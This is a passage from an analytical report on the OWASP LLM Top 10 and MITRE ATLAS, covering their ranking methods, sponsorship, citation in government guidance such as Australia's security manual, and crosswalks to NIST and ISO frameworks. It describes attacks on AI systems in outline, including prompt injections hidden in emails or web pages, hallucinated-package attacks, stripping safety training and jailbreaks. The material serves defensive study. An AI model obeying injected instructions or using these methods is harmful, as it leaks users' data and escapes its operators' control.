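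Alternatively, the project leads may have made an exception. ReversingLabs reports that the quarter-weight can move an entry "by a tier" when opinion and evidence are far apart, and that this balance determined every final rank. That would rule out an exception, although the mention of tiers suggests a more complicated rule than a plain average. But Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the low incident count as the main reason that prompt injection kept first place. That explanation would have been unnecessary if a formula had decided the rank.

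Invicti, ReversingLabs and Citadelo all give the weights, but none reports exactly what OWASP multiplied by them. Publishing each entry's vote score and incident score would settle the question. Based on what they do report, prompt injection's first place rests on practitioners' judgement, and the incident data did not independently confirm it.

### Strong defences as an explanation for the low count

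OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a defence effect.

The idea is plausible, but the same edition advises developers to assume that attackers will fool the model, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The idea could still be right if companies mostly contain the damage, so that when an injection succeeds, the fooled model has no access to anything valuable and nobody files a report. But containment depends on limiting what a model may do, and excessive agency ranked high in the incident records, which suggests that many companies have not set those limits.

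Labelling can also produce a low count. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle ring, and final harms in the centre. An attack can pass through all three. When a hidden instruction in an email makes an assistant leak a mailbox, a classifier that picks one label per record may file the case under disclosure, so the injection isn't counted. Disclosure and misinformation both had high counts in the records, and both are names for harms, which fits this explanation.

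Vulnerability databases may also be a cause, because they mainly cover products that many people install and have to patch. A company that repairs a chatbot on its own servers often has nothing to publish. Victims may also fail to notice an injection, or criminals may still find it easier to steal passwords.

The easiest test would be for reviewers to relabel a random sample of 400 of the 6,639 records by hand, marking every step of each attack. A sample of that size would estimate the share involving prompt injection to within about five percentage points. If that share were much higher than the classifiers' estimate, labelling would explain much of the puzzle.

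Other evidence would test more directly whether defences are the reason. If they are, logs from companies that filter traffic to language models should show many attempted injections and few successes, and poorly defended applications should suffer far more successful attacks than well-defended ones. If the logs show few serious attempts, criminals are not very interested yet. Confidential records from insurers and incident response firms could show how much the public databases miss.

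OWASP would also need to apply the explanation to every risk. Companies spend a lot on protecting their software supply chains, so a low incident count there could also reflect good defence. If a low count means that a risk is serious but well defended, and a high count also means that it is serious, no incident data could show that the voters were wrong.

### How MITRE builds ATLAS

ATLAS does not rank its techniques, so its editors only have to decide whether something belongs in the catalogue and how to describe it. Anyone can submit a technique, a mitigation or a case study. Much of the recent material came through Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. The Center is a research group that MITRE runs and member companies fund.

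Cunningham and Dotter credit Secure AI with helping to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Those additions equal over a quarter of the May 2026 total for techniques and sub-techniques and over a third of the total for case studies. The project also built the new submission process that outsiders use.

Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, give a rare view of which company brought what:

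- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, gathered material on membership inference, where an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data.
- Standard Chartered, a bank, helped describe how someone with a copy of a model's weights can strip out its safety training.
- Verizon drew attention to a social media user who keeps posting successful jailbreaks of new models.
- Intel pressed for logging of access to models as a defence.
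- HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, contributed a demonstration in which its own researchers hid ransomware inside an image recognition model.

The HiddenLayer demonstration is useful evidence because other researchers can try to repeat it. HiddenLayer also sells the kind of product that the demonstration shows customers need.

New techniques often enter ATLAS through case studies, such as ShadowRay. Ray is a program for spreading AI work over many machines, and one of its interfaces accepted jobs without checking who sent them. Ray's makers and security researchers disagreed over whether this was a flaw or a feature, so security scans left it out. Unknown attackers used it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate that the hijacked machines and computing time were worth almost $1 billion.

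Work on this and other cases led to four new techniques. Two of them, "Discover LLM Hallucinations" and "Publish Hallucinated Entities", are successive steps in one attack. An attacker notes the names of nonexistent software packages that a model recommends, publishes malicious packages under those names, and waits for someone to install them.

MITRE has two maturity labels above "feasible". "Demonstrated" means a red team or a similar exercise has made a technique work on a realistic AI system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Users of the ATLAS website can filter by label, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise threats. The labels help with that only partly, because a method that criminals used once gets the same label as one they use every day, and no label shows how much damage a technique does. Still, OWASP's list has nothing as simple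 for separating laboratory results from real attacks.

Some of the evidence stays private. In September 2024 MITRE opened a website where trusted contributors can report AI incidents and receive anonymised reports from others. Companies will probably disclose more privately than publicly. But if such a report shapes an ATLAS entry, outsiders cannot check whether the editors read it correctly.

Neither Colter and colleagues nor Cunningham and Dotter explain who at MITRE accepts a proposal, how many the editors reject, or whether the proposer is given reasons for the decision. They also give no budget for ATLAS. The member companies pay for the Center's share of the work, and MITRE as a whole gets most of its funding from federal contracts.

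### Sponsors and vendors

OWASP's LLM project takes money from companies that sell protection against the risks it ranks. It announced its sponsorship programme in the same press release as the 2025 list. OWASP members had been pressing the organisation to find more money for its projects. Dark Reading's *Is OWASP at Risk of Irrelevance* reports that OWASP's founder, Mark Curphey, won a seat on its 2023 board after campaigning for a funding model like the Linux Foundation's, in which donors support projects.

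For the 2026 edition, the project announced F5 and WitnessAI as new Gold Sponsors and Evoke Security and Mondoo as Silver Sponsors. WitnessAI's chief executive said in the press release that security teams need guidance on "runtime controls" for agents, which his company sells. Sponsors also advertise the connection. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* explains the list to potential customers and mentions that the company is a Gold Sponsor.

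The project ranks the risks, runs a directory of AI security products that address them, and accepts money from companies in that market. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security software company. OWASP received the project's new Agent Control Standard as an outside donation and does not name the donor in its announcement.

None of this shows that a sponsor bought a place on the list. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, which benefits companies that sell controls for agents, but the incident records supported the move. The records did not support ranking prompt injection first, and many vendors sell filters against it, but researchers with nothing to sell also consider it a serious unsolved problem. Sponsors could more easily influence the text of the entries. For instance, a sentence recommending runtime monitoring is valuable to a company that sells it. People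 who know the subject well tend to work for such companies, so excluding them would leave few authors. OWASP could instead publish contributors' employers beside the entries they wrote.

OWASP has faced questions about vendor influence before. In 2015 members complained about a vendor's marketing around Benchmark, an OWASP project for measuring how well security testing tools find flaws, and questioned the project's neutrality. According to OWASP (2016), board members responded by meeting the project's leaders and the vendor, then spent a two-hour board meeting on a plan. It included clearer review rules to ensure that projects were independent of vendors before OWASP promoted them from "Incubator" to "Lab" status.

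### Five tests for a consensus body

In Circular A-119, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of standards written only for government, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. The 2016 revision lists five features that a body producing such standards should have.

| Test | What the Circular asks for | OWASP LLM list | MITRE ATLAS |
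|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part on fair terms, under transparent procedures | Anyone can propose changes; voting rules unclear | Anyone can submit; member companies work more closely with the editors |
| Balance | A broad range of interests, with none dominating | Security vendors prominent; voters' employers not reported | Mostly large companies, many of them users of AI |
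| Due process | Public procedures, time to comment and fair handling of objections | Public issue tracker; project leads edit the result | Submission process; decisions made inside MITRE |
| Appeal | Impartial handling of complaints about procedure | None mentioned on the project page | None mentioned in the accounts of Secure AI |
| Consensus | General agreement after fair consideration of objections | A vote, adjusted by incident data | An editorial decision |

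OWASP comes closest on openness, and it claims on its project page that the list represents "a broad consensus". But a vote does not establish consensus in the Circular's sense, because the majority can win without answering objections. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he was sceptical of the high rank for excessive agency. He argued that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it may leave it less secure. A consensus body would have to consider his objection and try to resolve it.

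ATLAS draws on a more balanced group of companies than one might expect. Of the sixteen that Cunningham and Dotter thank, about half are banks, manufacturers, hospitals and other businesses that mainly use AI and have to defend it. Only four are primarily security companies. JPMorganChase gains little if ATLAS exaggerates a threat, since it would have to spend money defending against it. But the sixteen include no university, consumer group or small business, and only one leading AI developer, Microsoft.

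The lack of an appeal matters most when a catalogue contains a mistake. OWASP's web list faced this problem in 2017, when critics attacked two new entries in the draft. Under A7, companies were supposed to build attack detection into their applications, while A10 covered poorly protected programming interfaces. The project leader defended A7 in public, and a post in OWASP (2017) called the release the most open and visible yet. But new authors took over, and CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017) reports that they delayed their own draft to review data on at least 114,000 applications. The final list contained neither of the disputed entries.

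OWASP can correct itself under pressure, and in that case it did so within months. The pressure worked because thousands of developers already used the web list and cared about its contents. A single researcher with a sound objection to one of the LLM entries can only open a GitHub issue and hope that others notice it.

Neither catalogue comes from a voluntary consensus body as the Circular defines one. This has little legal consequence, because the Circular does not stop agencies from using other private documents. An agency can therefore mention LLM01 in its advice without breaking any rule.

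### Speed and the flaws of formal committees

Defenders of the catalogues can reply that a formal process would have made the catalogues worse, because attacks on AI systems change within months. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has added a rapid response report to analyse major incidents soon after they happen. A committee that had to resolve every objection before describing an attack might finish after attackers had switched to other methods. A wrong entry also does less harm if the editors can replace it the next month.

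Formal committees also have serious faults. Members need time and travel money, so large companies are well represented there too. In 2007 Sweden's standards institute threw out its vote on Microsoft's document format because a participant had voted more than once. A group of companies, many of them Microsoft partners, had joined shortly before the ballot.

Formal approval doesn't guarantee good security either. In the 2000s, NIST and ISO approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. Cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have built in a back door. The US National Security Agency had supplied those constants. NIST withdrew the method only in 2014, after leaked documents had strengthened the suspicion that the agency had built one in.

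Speed is a good reason not to hear every objection or run an appeals panel, since either would slow both catalogues down and neither could be finished in time for a monthly release. But much of what is missing would take almost no time to add. OWASP could publish how many people voted and whom they worked for. MITRE could name the people who approve new techniques and briefly explain each rejection.

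## How government guidance cites the catalogues

Government cybersecurity agencies often mention ATLAS and the OWASP lists, but usually only as further reading. Australia went furthest. From June 2024 to December 2025, its official security manual included a control telling developers to mitigate the risks on OWASP's LLM list. The agency in charge of the manual then withdrew that control and wrote its own, partly in OWASP's words.

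### How strongly the documents cite them

The force of a citation depends on what happens to a developer who ignores the catalogue. There are roughly four levels:

- Further reading: the document points to the catalogue for more information, and a developer can skip it and still follow all the advice.
- Source of definitions: the document takes over the catalogue's terms or explanations, so developers meet them even if they never open the catalogue.
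- Recommended method: the agency advises developers to use the catalogue for a particular task, such as working out the threats to a system.
- Requirement: a law, a government policy or a contract obliges someone to use the catalogue.

The main documents come from overlapping groups of agencies. In November 2023, 23 agencies from 18 countries, including France, Japan and Singapore, endorsed *Guidelines for secure AI system development* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that also handles cybersecurity, led work on *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2024. In April 2024, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations that run AI systems built by others.

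The Australian agency also publishes the Information Security Manual, a list of numbered controls for protecting computer systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information Security Manual June 2024 Changes* (2024) announced the control about the LLM list. The manual's current AI controls are in its chapter for developers, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026).

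| Document | Date | Wording | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC guidelines | November 2023 | ATLAS under "Further reading" and in a note on AI-specific threats | Further reading |
| *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* | January 2024 | "For more information" on threats and tactics, visit ATLAS | Further reading |
| NSA guidance | April 2024 | "Assess and document applicable threats", with ATLAS as a reference | Recommended method, weakly |
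| Australian manual | June 2024 to December 2025 | The risks on the LLM list "are mitigated" | Recommendation for most readers, closer to a requirement for some |
| Australian manual | September 2026 | OWASP's LLM and agentic lists and ATLAS under "Further information"; explanations close to OWASP's | Source of definitions |

The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* also belongs at the bottom of the scale, since it lists ATLAS and several OWASP pages as references.

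### The joint guides of 2023 and 2024

The 2023 guidelines ask providers to assess how AI-specific threats could affect their systems. A note there refers readers to an introductory page on the ATLAS website, and another recommends OWASP for general information on threat modelling. The guidelines do not mention the LLM Top 10, which was then three months old. They name prompt injection as an example of an attack but cite no source for it.

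ATLAS is also one of thirteen entries on AI development in the reading list at the end. Its inclusion doesn't show that all 23 agencies endorse it, just as the inclusion of a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks from AI doesn't show that they have all adopted that paper's views.

The 2024 guidance links ATLAS to a more specific task. It tells organisations to assess and document the threats to an AI system before deploying it, and cites ATLAS and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework at that step. Someone carrying out the step therefore has a reason to consult ATLAS. But the citation is only a bracketed number, so it is unclear whether the agencies want readers to work through the catalogue or are just crediting a source.

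A few lines later, the agencies advise the deployment team to plan its defences from the developer's threat model, and they cite OWASP's governance checklist for LLMs and its separate top ten for machine learning. They again leave out the LLM Top 10, even though the checklist comes from the same project.

For prompt injection, the risk that OWASP ranked first, the agencies recommend validating and sanitising all input. They cite their own 2023 guidelines, which gave no source.

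### Australia's control on the LLM list

Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate, one of the seven agencies behind that guidance, gave the LLM list a much stronger role. It added control ISM-1923, which says that the OWASP list's risks "are mitigated in the development of large language model applications". The 2025 edition of the agency's chapter for developers, *Guidelines for software development*, marks the control as applicable to every kind of system from non-classified to top secret.

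According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2025), organisations had no legal duty to comply with the manual unless legislation or another lawful authority compelled them. The manual's control ISM-1923 was therefore advice for a private company building a chatbot for its own customers.

Most federal departments had less freedom. The Department of Home Affairs' *Entities that must follow the PSPF* explains that they must apply the Protective Security Policy Framework, a set of government security rules. The framework requires departments to authorise their computer systems before use. The Attorney-General's Department's *Policy update* describes an earlier revision that based this procedure on the manual's risk process and clarified that departments need to consider the manual's controls. In July 2025 the government stated explicitly that AI systems must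 be authorised too, according to *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mallesons.

A department planning to launch a chatbot in September 2025 would have come across ISM-1923 while selecting controls and consulted OWASP's list. Its staff could plan a measure for each of the ten risks, or adapt the control to their system and record their decision. The department's chief information security officer would approve the selection, an assessor would check the measures, and the officer would then decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

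The department had to consider the OWASP list but did not have to eliminate every risk on it. Since nobody can eliminate prompt injection, "mitigated" could only mean reduced. The control did not specify how much reduction was required, so the officer had to decide.

Suppliers could become subject to the control through their contracts. Mallesons reports that government tenders increasingly require bidders to apply, at a minimum, the relevant measures in the framework or in technical manuals such as this one. A company that signed such a contract in 2025 to build an LLM application may have promised to mitigate the OWASP Top 10 even if the contract didn't mention OWASP.

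ISM-1923 also named no edition of the list. OWASP released its 2025 edition in November 2024, five months after the control took effect. The new edition added system prompt leakage and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and dropped model theft and insecure plugin design as separate entries. On a natural reading, this release by OWASP's volunteers changed the control's content, although the Australian agency had not altered its wording.

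### What replaced it

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual December 2025 changes* (2025) withdrew ISM-1923 and added eleven controls on developing AI applications. The notice gives no reason for the withdrawal.

The vagueness of "mitigated" can be at most part of the explanation, because the manual still contains ISM-1850, which says just as vaguely that developers mitigate OWASP's Top 10 for web applications. Another control covers OWASP's list for programming interfaces. The agency may have trusted those lists more because they were older and described flaws with known fixes. It may also have wanted controls for AI in general, since ISM-1923 applied only to language models.

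The web list therefore has more official force in Australia than the LLM list, even for chatbots. A department that puts a chatbot on its website is building a web application, so ISM-1850 applies to the site around the model.

The new AI controls still follow OWASP's categories. The table compares the manual's headings in September 2026 with the names of OWASP's 2025 entries.

| Heading in the manual | OWASP entry | Example of a control |
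|---|---|---|
| AI model poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Verify the source and integrity of training data |
| Unbounded consumption | Unbounded consumption | Limit the rate of queries to the model |
| Excessive agency | Excessive agency | Give an agent only the tools and permissions it needs |
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Check users' prompts for adversarial input |
| Sensitive data exposure and improper output | Sensitive information disclosure; improper output handling | Filter what the application produces |

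These headings cover six of OWASP's ten risks. Misinformation, system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses, and the supply chain have no separate headings, although the agency addresses part of the supply chain risk by telling developers to verify where their models come from. The agency seems to have found OWASP's categories useful without accepting the whole list. Leaving out misinformation makes sense for a cybersecurity manual, because false output often involves no attacker.

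The Australian Signals Directorate also adopted some of OWASP's explanations almost word for word. Its guidance and OWASP's 2025 entry, which volunteers wrote, both describe prompt injection as input that may force a model to "incorrectly pass prompt data to other parts of the model". This is a poor description, because an injection does not depend on data reaching the wrong part of the model.

The manual also contains a more obvious error. Its introduction to model poisoning describes applications that leak sensitive data through their output. That passage belongs under sensitive data exposure, where it also appears, so someone probably pasted it in the wrong place. The error was still there in September 2026, nine months after the section first appeared. Official publication evidently does not guarantee that an expert has checked every line.

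The controls have improved. The first one on adversarial prompts, ISM-1924, arrived together with ISM-1923 and called for developers to measure the "sentence perplexity" of users' prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable a piece of text is according to a language model. A high value can expose the gibberish that some attacks add to a prompt, but an injection in ordinary English looks normal. In September 2025 the agency broadened the control to adversarial input in general, but it still covered only what users type, so it missed instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

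New controls for agents filled that gap in September 2026. Under one, developers are to treat everything an agent retrieves as untrusted, even after filtering. The agency warns that developers cannot rely on filtering and labelling to eliminate indirect prompt injection.

Another limits the damage if an injection succeeds. When an agent uses a tool, it should have only the permissions that both the user and the task allow:

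effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ task's permissions.

Suppose an employee who can read email and payroll records asks an agent to sort the email. The task allows access only to email, so the agent cannot open the payroll records, even if a message in the inbox tricks it into trying. Ordinary software can enforce this rule outside the model. An assessor can also test the rule by having the agent request a payroll file, but no one could test an instruction to mitigate ten risks this way.

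For more information on these risks, the manual refers readers to OWASP's agentic list and the 2025 edition of its LLM list, although OWASP had released the 2026 edition a month earlier. The delay is understandable, but an official link can send people to an old ranking.

### Why agencies cite lists they did not write

Speed is one likely reason agencies cite the catalogues, since an agency can publish guidance sooner this way and write its own text later. In June 2024 the Australian agency covered ten risks with a single sentence citing OWASP. It took 18 months to replace that sentence with its own controls, and by September 2026 the section on AI applications had grown to 19 of them.

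A shared vocabulary also helps. Suppliers, assessors and foreign partners already know what "excessive agency" means, and they would have to translate a new government term for the same problem. Agencies can write their own lists. NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks on AI, and its 2025 edition added identifiers for them. The Australian manual also recommends this taxonomy, but it took its headings from OWASP.

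MITRE's position inside the US government's research system probably matters for ATLAS too. In December 2025 NIST published *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft on how to apply its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Two of its nine authors worked for NIST and seven for MITRE, including Marissa Dotter, who also works on ATLAS.

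People close to ATLAS help write federal guidance on the same subject. The arrangement is disclosed, since the title page lists everyone's employer, and it is normal for MITRE, which runs research centres for the government. These contributors know the catalogue well and can suggest it without lobbying. OWASP has no comparable position and has to rely more on officials who already use its lists.

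Megas and colleagues also asked outsiders which other guidelines, standards or mappings the final document should list as "informative references", and why. In NIST's framework, such references show possible ways to achieve an outcome, so a catalogue would remain optional even if NIST accepted it. Comments closed on January 30, 2026. NIST held three working sessions that spring, and its project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments".

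Personal connections explain less about the 2023 guidelines. The guidelines list 17 outside organisations as contributors, including Microsoft and IBM but not MITRE or OWASP. Microsoft and IBM had both helped create the matrix that became ATLAS, so one of them may have suggested it, or the American agencies may have known ATLAS from years of using ATT&CK. ATLAS is also older than the LLM Top 10, which is another explanation for why the reading list includes ATLAS but not the LLM Top 10.

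### What repeated citations prove

The Australian agency contributed to the 2023 guidelines, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 guidance and the Australian manual, so these are not four separate endorsements of ATLAS. All seven agencies behind the 2024 guidance had also signed the 2023 guidelines. They described the 2024 guidance as an expansion of those guidelines and said that it drew on *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*.

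A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let the likelihood ratio of a citation be

L = P(agency cites the catalogue | catalogue is good) / P(agency cites the catalogue | catalogue is poor).

Suppose an agency that studies a catalogue carefully cites a good one 80% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. Its citation then doubles the odds that the catalogue is good. If four agencies each did their own study and cited the catalogue, the odds would be multiplied by 2⁴ = 16. If the last three copied the first, they would have cited the catalogue whether it was good or poor, so the four citations together would only double the odds. These numbers are invented, but for any values, a copied citation shows that a catalogue is used and adds almost no evidence about its quality.

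The real citations fall somewhere in between. The agencies employ capable specialists, who would probably have noticed if ATLAS were worthless. But the agencies don't explain in any of these documents how they chose their references or whether anyone compared the catalogues with incident data. The unclear definition and the misplaced passage in the Australian manual suggest that their checking can be light.

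The projects have good reason to advertise official recognition, and doing so can bring them more of it. After an agency cites a catalogue, the publisher can mention the citation on its website, and officials elsewhere may then cite the catalogue because it appears widely recognised. OWASP's AI Exchange already promotes its influence on ISO and EU documents on its front page. It is hard to say how often such publicity sways an agency, since officials rarely record why they chose a reference.

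The agencies warn against treating a reference as approval. The NCSC and its partners state that links to third-party material are for information only and are not endorsements. The NSA and its partners say that nobody may use their guidance for advertising or product endorsement. A vendor that sells an ATLAS assessment as "NSA-recommended" would be ignoring that notice.

Still, a copied citation can be useful, because each additional agency that uses OWASP's names makes it easier for a supplier in one country to understand a requirement in another. This benefit comes from the shared labels and would exist even if OWASP had ranked the ten risks badly.

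Several agencies receive confidential reports of cyber incidents, which they could use to produce much better evidence about the catalogues' quality. They could try to classify every AI incident reported to them in a year with both catalogues, then publish how many fitted one entry, several or none. These figures would be more useful to other governments than another list of recommended reading.

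### What legal effect a citation has

A citation in guidance creates no legal duty by itself, even when the intended readers protect very sensitive systems. The NSA (2024) said in its press release that its guidance was meant to support owners of national security systems and defence contractors, which is different from ordering them to comply.

A catalogue becomes binding only when something with legal force refers to it, directly or through another document. In Australia, a supplier's contract could refer to the manual, which referred to OWASP through ISM-1923. The current manual has lacked that reference to OWASP since December 2025. An older contract might still bind the supplier to the OWASP catalogue if it specified the manual's 2025 edition, but a contract that refers to the manual "as updated" would no longer do so.

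US federal regulations avoid this uncertainty. An agency can make an outside document binding by incorporating it into a regulation, but only a specific edition. If OWASP published a new list, the old one would still apply until the agency changed the regulation. This prevents volunteers from suddenly changing companies' legal duties, but a regulation citing the 2025 LLM list would already be out of date.

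A well-known list can also matter in court or before a regulator without binding anyone. In 2003 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case in which it alleged that the clothing company Guess had not checked whether its website was vulnerable to SQL injection. In *Start with Security*, its 2015 guide for businesses, the commission wrote that Guess could have avoided the risk by testing for commonly known vulnerabilities like those OWASP identifies. OWASP's list helped to show that the flaw was foreseeable, although it created no duty for Guess.

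A regulator could make the same argument about prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in an email makes a company's assistant leak customer data, the company can hardly say that nobody had warned of such attacks, because LLM01 has described them since 2023 and government guidance has repeated the warning. It is harder to say what the company should have done, because prompt injection has no equivalent of the prepared statements that stop SQL injection.

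None of the government documents discussed here makes the current LLM list or ATLAS binding, and none reports an enforcement action based on either. An individual contract or another country's rules may still require their use. US federal agencies must already apply the SP 800-53 control catalogue, and Megas and colleagues mention that NIST is preparing versions of it for AI systems. If NIST made the use of ATLAS part of a control in those versions, federal agencies could no longer treat ATLAS as optional.

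## How crosswalks tie the catalogues to NIST and ISO documents

A crosswalk is a table that links the items of one framework to those of another. OWASP and MITRE have both published large crosswalks from their catalogues to official documents, and they did not need permission from NIST or ISO. A company that already follows SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 42001 can look up prompt injection in such a table and find controls it may already have in place. The catalogue then takes little extra work to adopt, though the company may also conclude, sometimes wrongly, that its old controls deal with the new attack.

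### How people make a crosswalk

*Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) describes NIST's recommended procedure for linking outside documents to its own. Whoever writes the mapping chooses the two documents, then records who will use it and why, what kinds of item it links, in which direction, and how complete it will be.

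A crosswalk's author also has to choose how specific each link should be. SP 800-53 has 20 families, each containing many controls. Linking prompt injection to the whole "System and Information Integrity" family is quick but helps almost nobody. Linking it to one control in that family, such as SI-10 on checking inputs, gives an engineer a specific requirement to implement.

Next, the crosswalk's author compares the items in pairs, names each relationship and records the reasoning. Scarfone and colleagues suggest having other experts review a sample early on, because otherwise one person's bias can affect the whole table. They complain that many existing mappings don't name the relationship, so readers learn that two items are related but have to work out how. Their method offers four styles for describing relationships.

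| Style | What each link records | Relationship types |
|---|---|---|
| Concept crosswalk | Two items are related | None |
| Supportive mapping | One item helps to achieve the other | Supports, is supported by, identical, equivalent, contrary, no relationship |
| Set theory mapping | How far the contents of two items coincide | Equal, subset, superset, intersects with, no relationship |
| Structural mapping | One item is part of another in a hierarchy | Parent-child |

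(NIST reserves "concept crosswalk" for the simplest style, while most people call any such table a crosswalk.)

In a set theory mapping, the author must also state whether the comparison is based on wording, meaning or practical result, because the choice can change how two items are related. For example, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework each have an item about managing identities and credentials, with nearly the same text, but one has "users" where the other has "individuals". The two items only intersect when compared by wording, but they are equal when compared by meaning, provided that both words refer to the same people.

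A supportive mapping can also show how necessary one item is to achieving another. For example, limiting an agent's tools is integral to giving it only the privileges it needs. Listing those tools precedes that step, and buying a particular permissions product is only an example of how to do it.

None of these types means "reduces the risk of", which is how a control relates to an attack. Least privilege, for example, isn't part of prompt injection and doesn't help anyone achieve it. So an author who links OWASP or ATLAS entries to controls has to use an existing type loosely, invent a new one or leave the relationship blank. Scarfone and colleagues allow custom styles but ask authors to contact NIST first, since too many styles would make mappings hard to combine.

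NIST collects finished mappings through its Online Informative References (OLIR) programme. NIST's *National OLIR Program* (2024) presents the programme as a consistent way to express how documents relate. Authors fill in a template and submit it to NIST for a public catalogue. The programme accepts concept crosswalks as well as supportive and set theory mappings, so an entry can still be just a list of pairs.

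Crosswalks to OWASP lists can be more precise. The Secure Controls Framework, an independent catalogue of security controls, has a mapping of OWASP's 2025 web list with separate columns for the basis of each link, the relationship and its strength.

### MITRE's links from ATLAS to SP 800-53

In spring 2025 NIST had not yet adapted SP 800-53 to AI, so people assessing a federal agency's chatbot had no official list of the controls that needed extra attention. MITRE staff wrote their own list in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), which connects ATLAS techniques to controls that agencies already know. The document carries a notice that its views are MITRE's own and not an official government position.

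The main table covers forty threats. Each row explains a threat, lists relevant controls, describes the remaining risk and names a related ATLAS technique. Kressel and colleagues sort the controls by the part of the system they protect: the environment (such as networks and storage), the AI platform, the model, or the data. They also provide interview questions, with expected answers, that assessors can ask a system's owners.

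Prompt injection has two rows of its own, both pointing to AML.T0051.

| Threat | SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | AC-03 access enforcement; SI-03 malicious code protection; SI-04 system monitoring; SI-10 information input validation |
| Indirect prompt injection | AC-06 least privilege; AU-06 audit record review; CM-05 access restrictions for change; SI-03; SI-04; SI-10 |

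In both rows on prompt injection, Kressel and colleagues write that "there is a limit to how effective the controls can be" and warn that a harmful prompt may not look malicious. A compliance officer who copies only the control numbers into a spreadsheet leaves out these caveats.

The direct injection row omits least privilege, although excess permissions are just as dangerous when a user gets the model to misuse them. Both rows list the same reason for the remaining risk, which is that prompts can come from any uncontrolled data source. That describes indirect injection, so someone probably copied the text from one row to the other.

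Some of the links to ATLAS are loose, and the table doesn't label relationship types, which would alert readers to this. The table links AI bias to the technique for poisoning training data, though the row mentions unrepresentative data, which needs no attacker. It links a failure to install software updates to a technique in which attackers search for published research on AI weaknesses. It also links content manipulation to prompt injection, but that row describes people who alter numbers or formatting in a document so that software misreads it.

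That third row also names Google's DocumentAI, and the next one mentions an "IRS gatekeeper" for incoming forms. The IRS is the US tax agency, so part of the table may have begun as advice on processing tax documents, and a hospital that uses these rows may be relying on someone's judgement about tax forms. Kressel and colleagues state their audience and scope, as NIST recommends, but they don't explain the IRS reference.

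### OWASP's own mappings

OWASP's LLM list includes mappings to other frameworks. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that the 2026 edition expands the mappings to NIST, ATLAS, the agentic list and CWE. CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, is another MITRE catalogue, covering types of software flaw. Its entry CWE-1427 covers programs that put outside input into a prompt without neutralising it. The same problem appears as a risk in OWASP's list and as an attack technique in ATLAS.

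The list includes these mappings. The 2026 edition passed 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, so many developers received links to official frameworks without searching for a crosswalk.

The project also publishes a much larger crosswalk as a separate tool. Emmanuel Guilherme Junior, who leads OWASP's work on data security for generative AI, created it, and it has grown quickly.

| Date | Entries | Frameworks |
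|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 41 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 41 | 21 |
| September 2026 | 51 | 25 |

Guilherme Junior writes in *GenAI Security Crosswalk* that the 41 entries came from the LLM Top 10, the agentic Top 10 and a list of 21 data security risks. OWASP counts four source lists in its September notice, *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026). The ten additional entries would fit one more Top 10, but the notice does not name it.

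The linked frameworks include NIST and ISO documents, the EU AI Act, and AIUC-1, a private certification scheme. Users can read the mappings as text files, search them on a website, or load them into their own programs. They can also export results in OSCAL, a NIST format that lets compliance software read control information.

It is hard to tell how much of this anyone has checked. OWASP describes the data security initiative's guidance as peer-reviewed and promises both automated and peer-reviewed validation of contributed data. But the automatic content check that Guilherme Junior lists covers sections, links and counts, so it would detect a missing heading but not a control unrelated to the risk. Neither OWASP's September notice nor the April documentation gives the number of mappings that a named reviewer has approved. Each link is therefore best treated as its author's suggestion unless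 a reviewer has signed it.

A full review would be manageable. If every entry linked to every framework, there would be 51 × 25 = 1,275 links to check. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 212 hours, or a little over five working weeks. Several reviewers would be better, because few people know both the ISO standards in detail and how language models behave.

The April version shows why a review would help. Guilherme Junior's summary of one file mentions alignment with Articles 14, 15 and 52 of the EU AI Act. The reference to Article 52 probably comes from the 2021 draft, where that article contained transparency duties. Those duties are now in Article 50, and Article 52 of the final Act sets out a procedure for classifying the most capable general-purpose models. The April version also links to ASVS 4.0.3, although OWASP had released ASVS 5.0, with new numbering, in May 2025.

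The GenAI Security Crosswalk's *Security Policy* lists incorrect citations of EU AI Act articles among the faults to report as security problems.

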